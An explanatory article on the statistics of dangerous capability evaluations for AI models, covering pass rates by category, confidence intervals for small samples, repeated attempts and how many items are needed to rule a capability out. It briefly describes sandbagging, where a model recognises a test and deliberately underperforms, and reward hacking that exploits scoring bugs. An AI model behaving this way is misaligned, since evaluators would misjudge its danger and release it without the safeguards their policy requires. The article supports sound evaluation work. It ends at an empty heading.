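# Per-category sample sizes in dangerous capability evaluations

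## How an overall pass rate can hide a dangerous category

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Developers run these tests before releasing a new model, and often during training. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of common practice from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, covers three subjects: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyber attacks, and autonomous AI research. Some tests are automated, with a program that gives the model questions or tasks and marks the results. Others need people, such as specialists who try to misuse the model, or volunteers who attempt a task with and without its help.

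An automated evaluation consists of items, which are distinct questions or tasks. An item might be a question about a failed laboratory procedure, or a piece of software with a flaw that the model has to find and exploit. An attempt is one run of the model on one item. Evaluators often run the model several times on each item, because it can fail on one attempt and succeed on another. The pass rate is the share of items, or of attempts, on which the model succeeds.

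Evaluators sort items into categories, such as a virology topic, a type of software exploit or a range of task lengths. The number of distinct items in a category is its cell size. Ten attempts at each of six items produce sixty results, but the cell size is still six.

Governments also test models. A centre in the US Commerce Department had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals do not hide what a model can do. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described a request that its officials report informally to a White House office, and ABC News' *Staff at the US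 center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) added that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work, but Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the two companies would not let it test their new models. Outsiders therefore depend heavily on what developers choose to publish about their own tests, including whether they break the results down by category.

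### From a score to a decision

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each area the company tracks. A model at the High level in biology could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI commits not to release such a model without safeguards against misuse. The Critical level covers qualitatively new kinds of threat and calls for safeguards during development as well. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also pairs thresholds with protections, though Anthropic says there that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

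No quick test measures "meaningful help to a novice", so developers rely on proxies. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated evaluations in advance, and a score that meets one suggests the model may have reached the capability. Staff compile the results for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for deeper research, such as expert testing or laboratory studies. It also considers how sound the tests were, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

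Evaluators can reach three verdicts on a capability. They rule it in when the evidence shows that the model has reached the threshold, and rule it out when the evidence shows that it has not. They judge the evidence insufficient when the data are consistent with a capability either above or below the threshold.

It is usually easier to show that a model has a capability than to show that it lacks one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success shows the model can do the task, while a failure may only mean that the evaluators did not elicit its best performance. Their example comes from one category of software flaw, the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows in one benchmark. After other researchers gave the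 same model better tools and a better working procedure, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra did have the capability, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The new evidence included a benchmark of 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and a few complete attacks on a hardened browser and operating system that the model put together in expert-led tests. The complete attacks are more persuasive than any average could be, since one working break-in is enough to show that the ability exists. OpenAI's *Safety overview* reports that the model went on general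 release with stronger protections against both misuse and unauthorised actions by the model itself.

### Two models with the same score

Most evaluations end with a pass rate rather than a break-in that anyone can point to. Suppose an evaluator tests two models on 200 cyber tasks, six of which belong to a rare category, such as escaping the sandbox of an up-to-date browser.

| | Rare category (6 tasks) | All other tasks (194) | Overall (200 tasks) |
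|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 solved (17%) | 39 solved (20%) | 40 solved (20%) |
| Model B | 5 solved (83%) | 35 solved (18%) | 40 solved (20%) |

Someone who saw only the last column would think the two models perform equally well. Model B's pass rate in the rare category is five times Model A's, but Model B has four fewer successes among the other 194 tasks, which cancels the difference in the overall pass rate.

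The reason is that an overall pass rate is a weighted average of the category pass rates, in which each weight is the category's share of the items:

overall pass rate = (share of items in category 1 × pass rate in category 1) + (share in category 2 × pass rate in category 2) + …

The rare category holds 6 of the 200 tasks, so its weight in the overall pass rate is 0.03. Model B's overall rate is 0.03 × 83% + 0.97 × 18%, or 2.5 points from the rare category and 17.5 from everything else. Model A gets 0.5 points from the rare category and 19.5 from everything else. A model that went from solving none of the rare tasks to solving all six would gain three points overall. If the developer had set its indicative threshold at an overall score of 30%, a model that solved all six rare tasks would still need 54 successes elsewhere to reach it.

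The overall pass rate weights each category by how many tasks the designers happened to write for it. If they had written 60 rare tasks and 140 others, and each model's pass rate within each category had stayed the same, Model A would have scored 19% and Model B 38%, even though neither model would have been any more or less dangerous.

An evaluation can end up with many tasks of one kind and few of another because hard, realistic tasks take longer to build and public competitions offer a ready supply of easier ones. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off between the quality and quantity of tests when resources are limited. It also points to a student hacking competition that several groups have used to test AI models, although some of its challenges, such as finding a way through a maze, have little to do with security. In a plain average,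 a maze counts for as much as a browser escape. This way of choosing tasks does not tie the number in each category to the damage someone could do with the skill.

Evaluators could instead weight categories by potential harm, but they would first have to agree on how much worse one category is than another. Weighting a small category heavily would also make the overall score depend on very few results. If the six rare tasks carried half the weight, changing the result of one task would move the overall score by about eight percentage points.

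Gekker and colleagues find it difficult to merge many results into one score for a related reason: whether a model that succeeds at 5% of tasks is dangerous depends on the threat. In the example, 5% is ten tasks, so a model with that score could pass all six of the rare ones.

### One workable route, or every step

An average often summarises an ordinary benchmark reasonably well. People bring a coding assistant a mixture of jobs, and its pass rate on a similar mixture is a fair forecast of how often it will help them. Barnett and Thiergart accept such forecasts for new questions drawn from the same set, but note that real tasks do not come from a standardised set. Attackers in particular do not choose tasks at random. An intruder trying to get into a network can use whichever technique works, and loses little except some time when the model fails at the others. If the categories are alternative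 ways in, the relevant figure is the model's pass rate in its strongest category, which is 83% for Model B and 20% for Model A.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber attack has this either-or form. A model meets it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out a novel attack from start to finish when given only a general goal. A model that is strong at one therefore meets the threshold even if it is weak at the other. Barnett and Thiergart argue that to rule out misuse, evaluators would have to examine every route an attacker could exploit. Gekker and colleagues likewise want test suites to cover different types of flaw, programming languages and settings, to guard against a model that improves sharply in only one area.

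Some harmful projects are different because every step has to succeed. OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat into five stages, from the first idea to release, and a person who cannot complete one of them cannot finish the project. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares this to a gate and a ladder. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is whatever helps that actor reach it, including expertise, money, materials and equipment. A model can add rungs and still leave a gap, for example when it helps design an experiment but cannot supply the materials.

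There is some evidence of such gaps. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Yet a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that AI help had no significant effect on completing several stages of the practical work. That trial used mid-2025 models, so it is weak evidence about current ones, but it shows that people can gain a great deal at one step without finishing the project.

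This is a serious objection to treating Model B as dangerous because of its results in one category. If a browser escape is useless to an attacker who cannot also deliver the attack and avoid detection, a model that is good only at browser escapes may add little risk.

The overall pass rate is still misleading despite this objection. Suppose a project has five steps, and a model has a 90% chance of success at four of them and a 5% chance at the fifth. If the steps are independent, and the person has one try at each and no other help, the chance of completing the project is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05, or about 3%. The average across the steps is 73%, which looks alarming. If a new model raises the weak step to 50%, the average rises by only nine points, to 82%, but the chance of completion rises tenfold, to 33%. If the weak step is also the one with six test items, the overall score again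 barely reflects the category that matters most.

The weakest step also depends on who is using the model. One of Anthropic's biological and chemical thresholds concerns a well-funded team with recent PhDs that lacks only the rare expertise of a few world-leading specialists. A model that is strong in one narrow category could supply that expertise. The Frontier Model Forum also raises the possibility that an attacker could combine two models, each of which covers the other's weak step.

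Many real threats mix the two structures, with several routes for the attacker to choose from and a chain of steps in each. To attack the browser, for example, Astra had to get code running in it, escape the sandbox and then execute commands on the underlying computer. To interpret a category result, evaluators need to know whether the category is a whole route, one step among several, or a step the likely attacker can already manage alone.

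### The two errors

Reporting the rare category separately keeps the average from hiding it, but the category has only six tasks. Model B may be good at browser escapes in general, or the six tasks the designers wrote may happen to suit it. Model A's single success may likewise understate its ability. With so few tasks, the confidence interval, a range of true pass rates compatible with the result, is wide.

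An evaluation can miss a capability that the model has, and the developer may then release the model without the safeguards that its own policy requires. It can also mistake noise for a capability. Security researchers and biologists then lose access to a useful tool for no benefit, and, as Gekker and colleagues warn, people may stop trusting the evaluation by the time a real danger appears. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers may lean towards further assessment when in doubt, since missing a harmful capability is worse than running an extra round of tests. This reasoning supports another test more strongly than it supports withholding a model, which has much greater downsides.

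When the number of results in a category is fixed, evaluators can miss fewer dangerous models only by flagging more harmless ones, and vice versa. Suppose the rare category has six independent results, and that a true pass rate of 20% is harmless and one of 50% is dangerous. If evaluators flag models with three or more successes, they will flag about 10% of harmless models and miss about 34% of dangerous ones. If they flag models with two or more, they will miss only about 11% of dangerous models but flag about 34% of harmless ones.

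## What a handful of items can and cannot show

The six browser tasks in the example are a sample. Evaluators want to know how often a model would succeed at tasks of that kind, including the many that nobody has written. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as random draws from an infinite, unseen population of possible questions. The true pass rate is the model's average over that population, and the observed pass rate is an estimate of it.

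Suppose the evaluators draw n items independently and the model attempts each one once. Every attempt then has the same chance p of success, where p is the true pass rate, and the number of successes X follows a binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n items the model solves. A model with a true pass rate of 50% has a 9% chance of solving exactly five of six tasks and a 9% chance of solving exactly one. Two models of identical ability could therefore produce Model B's and Model A's scores, although this would be unlikely.

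### Intervals for six items

The exact confidence interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, uses the binomial formula to work backwards from the score to the true rate. Its lower end is the rate at which a score of k or more would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which a score of k or less would occur only 2.5% of the time:

lower end: P(X ≥ k) = 0.025

upper end: P(X ≤ k) = 0.025

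For five successes in six, the lower end of the interval solves 6p^5(1 − p) + p^6 = 0.025, which gives 36%. The upper end solves 1 − p^6 = 0.025, which gives 99.6%. By symmetry, the interval for one success in six runs from 0.4% to 64%. If evaluators repeated the evaluation many times with fresh items, intervals made this way would contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate was, but this guarantee makes the intervals wider.

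The Wilson interval, from 1927, is an approximation that is usually narrower. Writing p̂ for the observed pass rate k/n, and z for 1.96, it is:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The extra terms pull the centre of the interval towards 50%, strongly when n is small and hardly at all when it is large.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution for what the evaluators believed about the pass rate before the test. If they considered every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, their belief after k successes in n items is the beta distribution Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), and the interval covers its middle 95%. Evaluators can then make the kind of statement people usually want, such as that Model B's true rate has a 94% probability of being above 50%, given the uniform prior. A confidence interval gives no such probability, because its confidence level is how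 often the method would produce an interval containing the true rate over many repetitions.

The table compares these three with the formula most people learn first, the normal approximation p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

| Method (95%, two-sided) | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 (Model A) | 5 of 6 (Model B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −13% to 46% | 54% to 113% |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 0% to 46% | 0.4% to 64% | 36% to 99.6% |
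| Wilson | 0% to 39% | 3% to 56% | 44% to 97% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.4% to 41% | 4% to 58% | 42% to 96% |

The normal approximation gives impossible values, and no uncertainty for a model that fails every task. The other three methods roughly agree. Suppose again that a true rate of 20% is harmless and one of 50% is dangerous. Model A's exact interval contains both rates, so the evidence is insufficient to tell which level it is at. Model B's interval excludes 20% but runs from well below 50% to nearly 100%, so six tasks are enough to show that its true rate is above the harmless level, but not that it has reached the dangerous one.

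Model B's five successes on six items, against Model A's one, are not quite enough to show that Model B is better. Fisher's exact test calculates how often a gap at least this large would arise if the two models were equally good. The models had six successes in twelve results, and there are 924 ways to choose which six results are successes. Model B gets five or more of them in 37 of those ways, or 4.0%. Counting equally large gaps in Model A's favour doubles this to 8.0%, which is above the conventional 5% cut-off. The normal approximation gives 0.2%.

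Other methods can make the evidence look stronger or weaker. Fisher's test is conservative in small samples, and a Bayesian comparison with uniform priors gives a 98.5% probability that Model B has the higher true rate. But both models attempted the same six tasks, so only the tasks on which their results differ are evidence of which is better. If Model A's one success is among Model B's five, there are four such tasks, all in Model B's favour. With two equally good models, all four would favour the same model 12.5% of the time. The evidence is weaker still if evaluators compared many categories and picked out the most striking one, since chance alone will eventually produce a gap like this.

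Six items can be informative even when the intervals are wide. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures evidence by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Five successes in six are 61 times as probable at a true rate of 50% as at 20%. One success in six is only four times as probable at 20% as at 50%. An evaluator who considered only those two rates and began with even odds would therefore still put a 19% chance on Model A being dangerous.

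The worse a mistake would be, the stronger the evidence must be. In Kaur's example, a regulator starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay, so the regulator needs a likelihood ratio of 100 before letting a model through. Even a model that failed all six tasks would not qualify, because that result is only 17 times as probable with a true success rate of 20% as with one of 50%.

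### When the model solves nothing

A complete failure is the result a developer most wants to see in a dangerous category. If the true pass rate is p, the chance of failing n independent items in a row is (1 − p)^n. The largest rate that would still produce a clean run of failures 5% of the time therefore satisfies:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is a one-sided 95% upper bound. It is a little lower than the upper end of the two-sided exact interval, which leaves only 2.5% on each side. For six items, the one-sided bound is 39% and the two-sided interval ends at 46%.

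For larger samples, p is close to 3/n. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Medical researchers call this approximation the rule of three, and Kaur traces its formal statement to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| Items, all failed | Upper bound on the true pass rate | Shortcut 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
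| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 59 | 5% | 5.1% |
| 299 | 1% | 1.0% |

If a model solves none of five tasks, its developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that it would fail more than half of such tasks. That may not be reassuring if attackers can choose among many targets. Even zero successes in 20 tasks is compatible with a true success rate of 14%, and a model with that rate has a 78% chance of breaking at least one of ten independent targets.

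The upper bound falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of items, so each further reduction requires more items than the last. Going from 5 items to 10 lowers it by 19 percentage points, while going from 59 to 299 lowers it by four. The same formula gives a lower bound when a model solves every item. If it solves six out of six, the one-sided lower bound on its true success rate is 61%.

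If a model succeeds on one of six items, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate starts at 0.4%, so the result gives almost no information about how often the model would succeed. A single success can still be decisive when a threshold depends on whether a model has an ability at all, as with Astra's complete attacks on a hardened browser.

### Why the usual error bars fail

Miller, who works at Anthropic, urged evaluators to report a standard error with every score and to form 95% intervals by adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors. This again uses the normal approximation, which rests on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Miller says the number of questions must be large for this to apply. A worked example in the paper gives about 1,000 questions as a reasonable size for a new evaluation.

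Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested what happens when the condition fails. They drew 100 true pass rates uniformly at random between 0 and 100%. For each rate, they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), or 80,000 evaluations in all. They calculated intervals by several methods and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true rate.

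Even with 100 items, normal-approximation 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse in smaller samples. The same calculation for six items gives about 68%. Most of the shortfall comes from scores of 0 and 6, which produce intervals of zero width that almost certainly miss the true rate. When all true rates are equally likely, so are the seven possible scores, so this happens two times in seven.

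Bootstrap intervals, which are built by resampling the observed results many times, also fell short of 95% coverage. If a model fails all six items, every resample also contains six failures, so the interval has no width. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at every sample size, while the exact interval contained it more often than that. Bowyer and colleagues therefore recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single model and Bayesian intervals for comparing two. When they tried data that did not match their uniform prior, the Bayesian intervals tended to be too wide in small samples, which is safer than being too narrow.

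Their argument also applies to large benchmarks when someone reads the result for just one part. Their example is Big Bench, which people often break down into sub-tasks. They insist that analysts should treat each sub-task separately and not rely on the size of the whole. Specialised benchmarks can have even smaller parts. FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark they also cite, has around 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

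More recent simulations in Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) broadly agree. Arawjo compared methods for samples of 15 to 100 items, again recommending the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail scores and strongly advising against the bootstrap. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. That is a sensible default for a general tool, but for a dangerous category it would hide what little the evaluators know, because an exact interval is valid even for six items and its width shows how uncertain the result is.

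The exact interval may also be preferable here, despite the advice to use Wilson. Bowyer and colleagues averaged their results over all true rates, and a method can do well on average but badly at particular rates. With six items and a true rate just under 3%, the Wilson interval contains the true rate only about 83% of the time, because a single success puts the whole interval above it. The same problem occurs just above 97%, where a single failure makes a very capable model look weaker than it is. The exact interval's coverage never drops below 95%. A developer making a decision about one model and one category can't rely on average coverage, so the extra width seems worthwhile.

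Miller's advice on related questions has a similar problem. Many evaluations contain clusters, such as several questions about one passage or several exploits for one program, and a model that solves one item in a cluster will probably solve the others. The ordinary standard error doesn't account for this. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds a term for the correlation between scores in the same cluster. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one.

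The correction for clustering needs many clusters, because it estimates the variation between them from the data. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with clustered questions, even the clustered intervals contained the true rate too rarely when the sample was small. Only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own pass rate performed properly at every sample size.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found the same weakness in real results. Scores on 100 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. Resampling whole templates, a method closely related to the clustered standard error, produced 95% intervals that contained the true score only 85% of the time with ten templates. For coding tasks taken from a single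 software repository, the equivalent intervals never contained the true score, because one repository gives no information about how repositories differ. Qiu instead took the correlation between problems from the same source from earlier evaluations and used it to widen the ordinary intervals. The widened intervals contained the true score between 93% and 98% of the time on samples drawn from few sources.

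Miller's view of items as a sample, in which related items count for less, still holds, but the 1.96 formula doesn't work for a category of six items.

### Why more attempts do not replace more items

Evaluators who are short of items often have computing budget to spare, and an obvious use for it is to run the model on each item many times. This reduces only one of two sources of error. If the model makes m attempts at each of n items, then:

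variance of the pass rate = (variance between items)/n + (variance between attempts at the same item)/(n × m)

The first term depends on which items the designers wrote, and more attempts at each item don't change it. Miller considers a case where item difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial. Unlimited attempts at each item would remove two thirds of the variance, and only adding new items would reduce the remaining third.

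For the same reason, a fixed number of attempts gives a more precise estimate when it covers more items than when it repeats a few. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) consider 400 attempts when the variance between items is about five times that between attempts. Four attempts at each of 100 items give a standard error 68% lower than 40 attempts at each of ten. The paper also gives a simpler formula for the standard error that divides by the total number of attempts. Evaluators should avoid that formula because it treats repeats as new items.

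The effective sample size expresses the loss as a single number:

effective sample size = n × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between items. If ρ is 0, the items are interchangeable, and repeating an item is as informative as trying a new one. If ρ is 1, the model always succeeds or always fails on a given item, so repeated attempts add no information.

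Results from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, can be used to estimate ρ for tasks near the limit of a model's ability. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 was predicted to succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

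If the tasks with mixed results each have a 0.5 chance of success, the success probabilities are 1, 0 and 0.5 in equal shares, with an average of 0.5. The variance between tasks is (0.25 + 0.25 + 0)/3, or 1/6. The total variance of a single pass-or-fail result with an average of 0.5 is 0.5 × 0.5, or 1/4. Dividing 1/6 by 1/4 gives a ρ of about 0.67.

METR typically ran eight attempts per task in the data behind *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). For one task, the formula gives an effective sample size of 8/(1 + 7 × 0.67), or about 1.4, so eight attempts provide about as much information as single attempts at 1.4 independent tasks. Even a thousand attempts would add little, because the effective sample size per task cannot exceed 1/ρ, which here is 1.5. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) derives the same limit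 for AI models that grade one answer repeatedly. The sixty results mentioned earlier, from ten attempts at each of six items, have an effective sample size of about nine.

The figure of 0.67 is rough. If the middle third were spread evenly between near-certain failure and near-certain success, ρ would be about 0.78 and the eight attempts would be worth even less. But the true ρ may also be somewhat lower than 0.67, because GPT-5 might sometimes fail some of the tasks it "always" solved. A task that the model would solve 80% of the time has a 26% chance of producing six successes in six runs.

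Direct measurements give a similar range. Mustahsan and colleagues ran AI agents 64 times on each question in GAIA, a test of general research and tool use, and found values of ρ from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and difficulty level. At those values, eight attempts at one question provide as much information as 1.2 to 2.6 independent questions.

Confusing attempts with items is most misleading when the model never succeeds. Six tasks with eight failures each make 48 failures, and putting 48 into the zero-success formula gives an upper bound of 6%. But if the model can reliably solve some share of the tasks in the category and can never solve the others, the eight attempts only confirm that it can't solve these six. The upper bound on the share it can solve is still 39%, the same as with one attempt per task. Substituting the effective sample size into the exact formula does not properly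 fix the problem either. Kaur points out that the exact interval needs a whole number of independent trials, and that a model that represents the correlation directly, such as a beta-binomial, is better.

Published results do not always make the unit clear. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported harmful responses on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card gave only the number of prompts that led to harmful responses. A reader can calculate an interval for the share of such prompts (0.3% to 3.1%), but not for the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

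Repeated attempts are still useful because an attacker can usually try again. Evaluators therefore need to know whether a model that fails once will succeed within fifty tries. Here too, a run of failures is weak evidence that the model can't solve a problem. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) notes that a problem the model has never solved may still have a small positive success rate, so the upper bound on the share of problems it could eventually solve is close to 100% even when some remain unsolved.

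Repeats also show how reliable the model is on the particular items in the test, which is useful to know but doesn't establish how reliable it is across the category. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of 100 software engineering tasks with five runs each, reports a headline interval for how much the score would move with a different set of tasks and a separate figure for the noise between runs.

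### Errors outside the interval

Every interval so far depends on the items being a random sample from the category and on each result correctly recording what the model can do. If either condition fails, the interval can be narrow but wrong.

Designers write the browser escape tasks they know how to write rather than sampling at random from all possible browser escapes, so six tasks might depend on the same kind of memory error. A model that has never learned to exploit that error would fail all six but could still be good at the rest of the category. Kaur puts the point mathematically: finding no harmful results on one distribution of tasks places no upper limit on the rate of harmful results under another, unless some further assumption links the two. Adding a hundred more tasks of the same kind would narrow the interval, but it would still estimate the model's success rate on that kind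 of task, not on the whole category.

Faulty grading matters more in a small category because each item makes up a larger share of the score. If a reviewer finds that one of Model B's five successes exploited a bug in the scoring program, the score drops to four of six and the exact interval widens to between 22% and 96%. METR has people review suspicious runs for reward hacking, where a model earns credit by gaming the test instead of doing the task. METR also sometimes has to repair the tasks.

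Arawjo found that when another AI model grades the results, statistical tests on its uncorrected grades produce false positives even when it agrees closely with human graders. Arawjo's correction requires a random sample of at least 15 human grades. A category of six items is too small for that, but small enough for experts to grade every result themselves.

Weak elicitation biases the pass rate downwards, and the bias can be much larger than anything in the tables above. In the buffer-overflow example, GPT-4 Turbo's pass rate rose about fourteenfold, from 5% to 71%, with a better set-up. If evaluators with a set-up as weak as the first one saw 59 failures in a row, the zero-success formula would give them an upper bound of 5%, but the pass rate with good tools could be as high as 70%.

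Evaluators can check for this by running the same procedure on a reference model known to have the capability and recording how often the procedure reveals it. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the rate, and argues that readers cannot weigh a negative result without it.

The check fails if the model under test is sandbagging, which means recognising an evaluation and deliberately doing badly on it. Such a model may make one decision that determines its result on every item. Its failures are then almost perfectly correlated, and 299 of them may contain little more information than one. A reference model that tries its best would give evaluators false confidence in their procedure, which would reveal that model's ability but miss what the other model was hiding.

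## How many items a category needs

The number of items a category needs depends on what the evaluators want to claim. Six browser tasks can be enough to prove that a model can escape a browser sandbox, but even failing all six wouldn't show that it succeeds less than 10% of the time. Evaluators commonly make four claims: that a capability is present, that the model's success rate is below some limit, that two models differ, and that the success rate is known to within some margin. Unless stated otherwise, the minimums below assume independent items drawn at random from the category, one attempt at each, and correct grading.

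### Showing that a capability is present

A single genuine success is enough, as Barnett and Thiergart argue, so the minimum is one item, as long as the model solves it.

What evaluators have to plan for is giving the model enough chances to show an ability it has. If its true pass rate is p, the chance of at least one success in n items is 1 − (1 − p)^n. This reaches 95% when:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

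For a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, a category needs five items if the model's true success rate is 50%, 29 if it is 10%, and 299 if it is 1%. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods*, a post on the Alignment Forum, instead uses the average number of trials until the first success, which is 1/p, or 100 at a rate of 1%. The post argues that even this number makes simple repetition impractical for rare successes. At a rate of 1%, 100 items would still produce no successes 37% of the time.

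Grading errors matter more as the number of items grows. If the scoring program wrongly credits 1% of failures, a model with no ability has a 45% chance of at least one false success over 59 items. A reviewer should therefore confirm any success that would settle the question, preferably by reproducing it.

The items also have to be of the right difficulty. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, place tests and models on one scale of danger and assume that a model fails every test above its own level. Only tests between the threshold and the model's level can then reveal that it has crossed the threshold, and the chance that they do so is:

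1 − exp(−total test sensitivity between the threshold and the model's level)

A total of 3 gives a 95% chance of detection, and a total of 1 gives 63%. When a model has only just crossed the threshold, hardly any tests lie in this range, so having many easier items doesn't help. The single scale is a strong simplification, since a model can be good at one dangerous skill and poor at another, but the point about difficulty would hold within each category.

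### Showing that a rate is below a limit

A developer who wants to rule a capability out needs a limit on the true pass rate, which depends on how much risk is tolerable. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026), in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat the claim as a one-sided hypothesis test. The test starts by assuming the worse case, that the true rate is at or above the limit p₀. Evaluators reject this assumption only if a model exactly at the limit would rarely score as low as the model they tested. If it solved k of n items, the condition is:

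P(X ≤ k, given n items and a true rate of p₀) ≤ 0.05

This puts the burden of proof on the claim of safety. If evaluators instead assumed the capability was absent unless they found significant evidence of it, the smallest tests would be the easiest to pass.

With no successes, the condition becomes (1 − p₀)^n ≤ 0.05, the zero-success bound from the previous section. Evaluators can also allow for one or two successes if they use more items.

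| Limit to exclude | Items if no success is allowed | Up to one success | Up to two successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The tests in the first column, which allow no successes, need the fewest items, but models well below the limit often fail them. With a 10% limit, a model with a true rate of 2% has only a 56% chance of passing the 29-item test. Its chance rises to 77% with 46 items and one success allowed, and to 88% with 61 items and two allowed. A developer who expects occasional successes would do better to use the larger test.

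Evaluators have to choose the number of items and the number of successes they will allow before they see any results. Some might plan for 29 items with no successes allowed, see one success, and add 17 more items to try to pass the 46-item test, which allows one. A model whose true success rate is exactly at the 10% limit then has two chances to pass, and the risk of wrongly clearing it rises from 4.7% to 7.2%.

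No number of items can support a limit of zero, because the required sample grows without bound as the limit shrinks. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove a related result in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* for claims that a model follows a rule on every task in a large set. Unless evaluators know something about how the model's errors relate to the tasks, all the errors could lie in a small, untested part of the set.

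#### Stopping early

Evaluators can look at results as they arrive if they set the stopping rules in advance. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. After each item, the evaluators update the likelihood ratio comparing an acceptable rate with the limit. They stop when the ratio is high enough to clear the model or low enough to give up on clearing it.

If the limit is 10% and the acceptable rate is 1%, each failure multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, and each success multiplies it by 0.01/0.10, or 0.1. If the evaluators clear the model when the ratio reaches 20 and stop without clearing it when the ratio falls to 1/20, each type of error has a probability of at most 5%. A model that never succeeds is cleared after 32 items. One success cancels about 24 failures, so a model that succeeds once needs 57 items to be cleared. Two successes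 in the first 18 items end the test without clearing the model.

A fixed test with the same two error limits needs 61 items. The sequential test needs 32 for a model with no ability and about 40 on average for one with a true rate of 1%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report similar savings, up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

A sequential test does not reduce the 29-item minimum. Any rule that cleared a model after 28 straight failures would clear a model at the 10% limit at least 5.2% of the time. A sequential test also reduces running time more easily than it reduces the work of writing items. The designers can't know in advance that they will need only 32 items, so they must either write the full set or keep specialists available to write more.

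Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations were statistically underpowered. These evaluations had reported that a capability was absent, but they had too little data to support the limits their policy claims implied. Readers can use the table to make a rough check themselves. If a category has fewer than 29 items, then even if a model fails all of them, the result can't support the claim that its true success rate is below 10%.

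### What a clean result is worth

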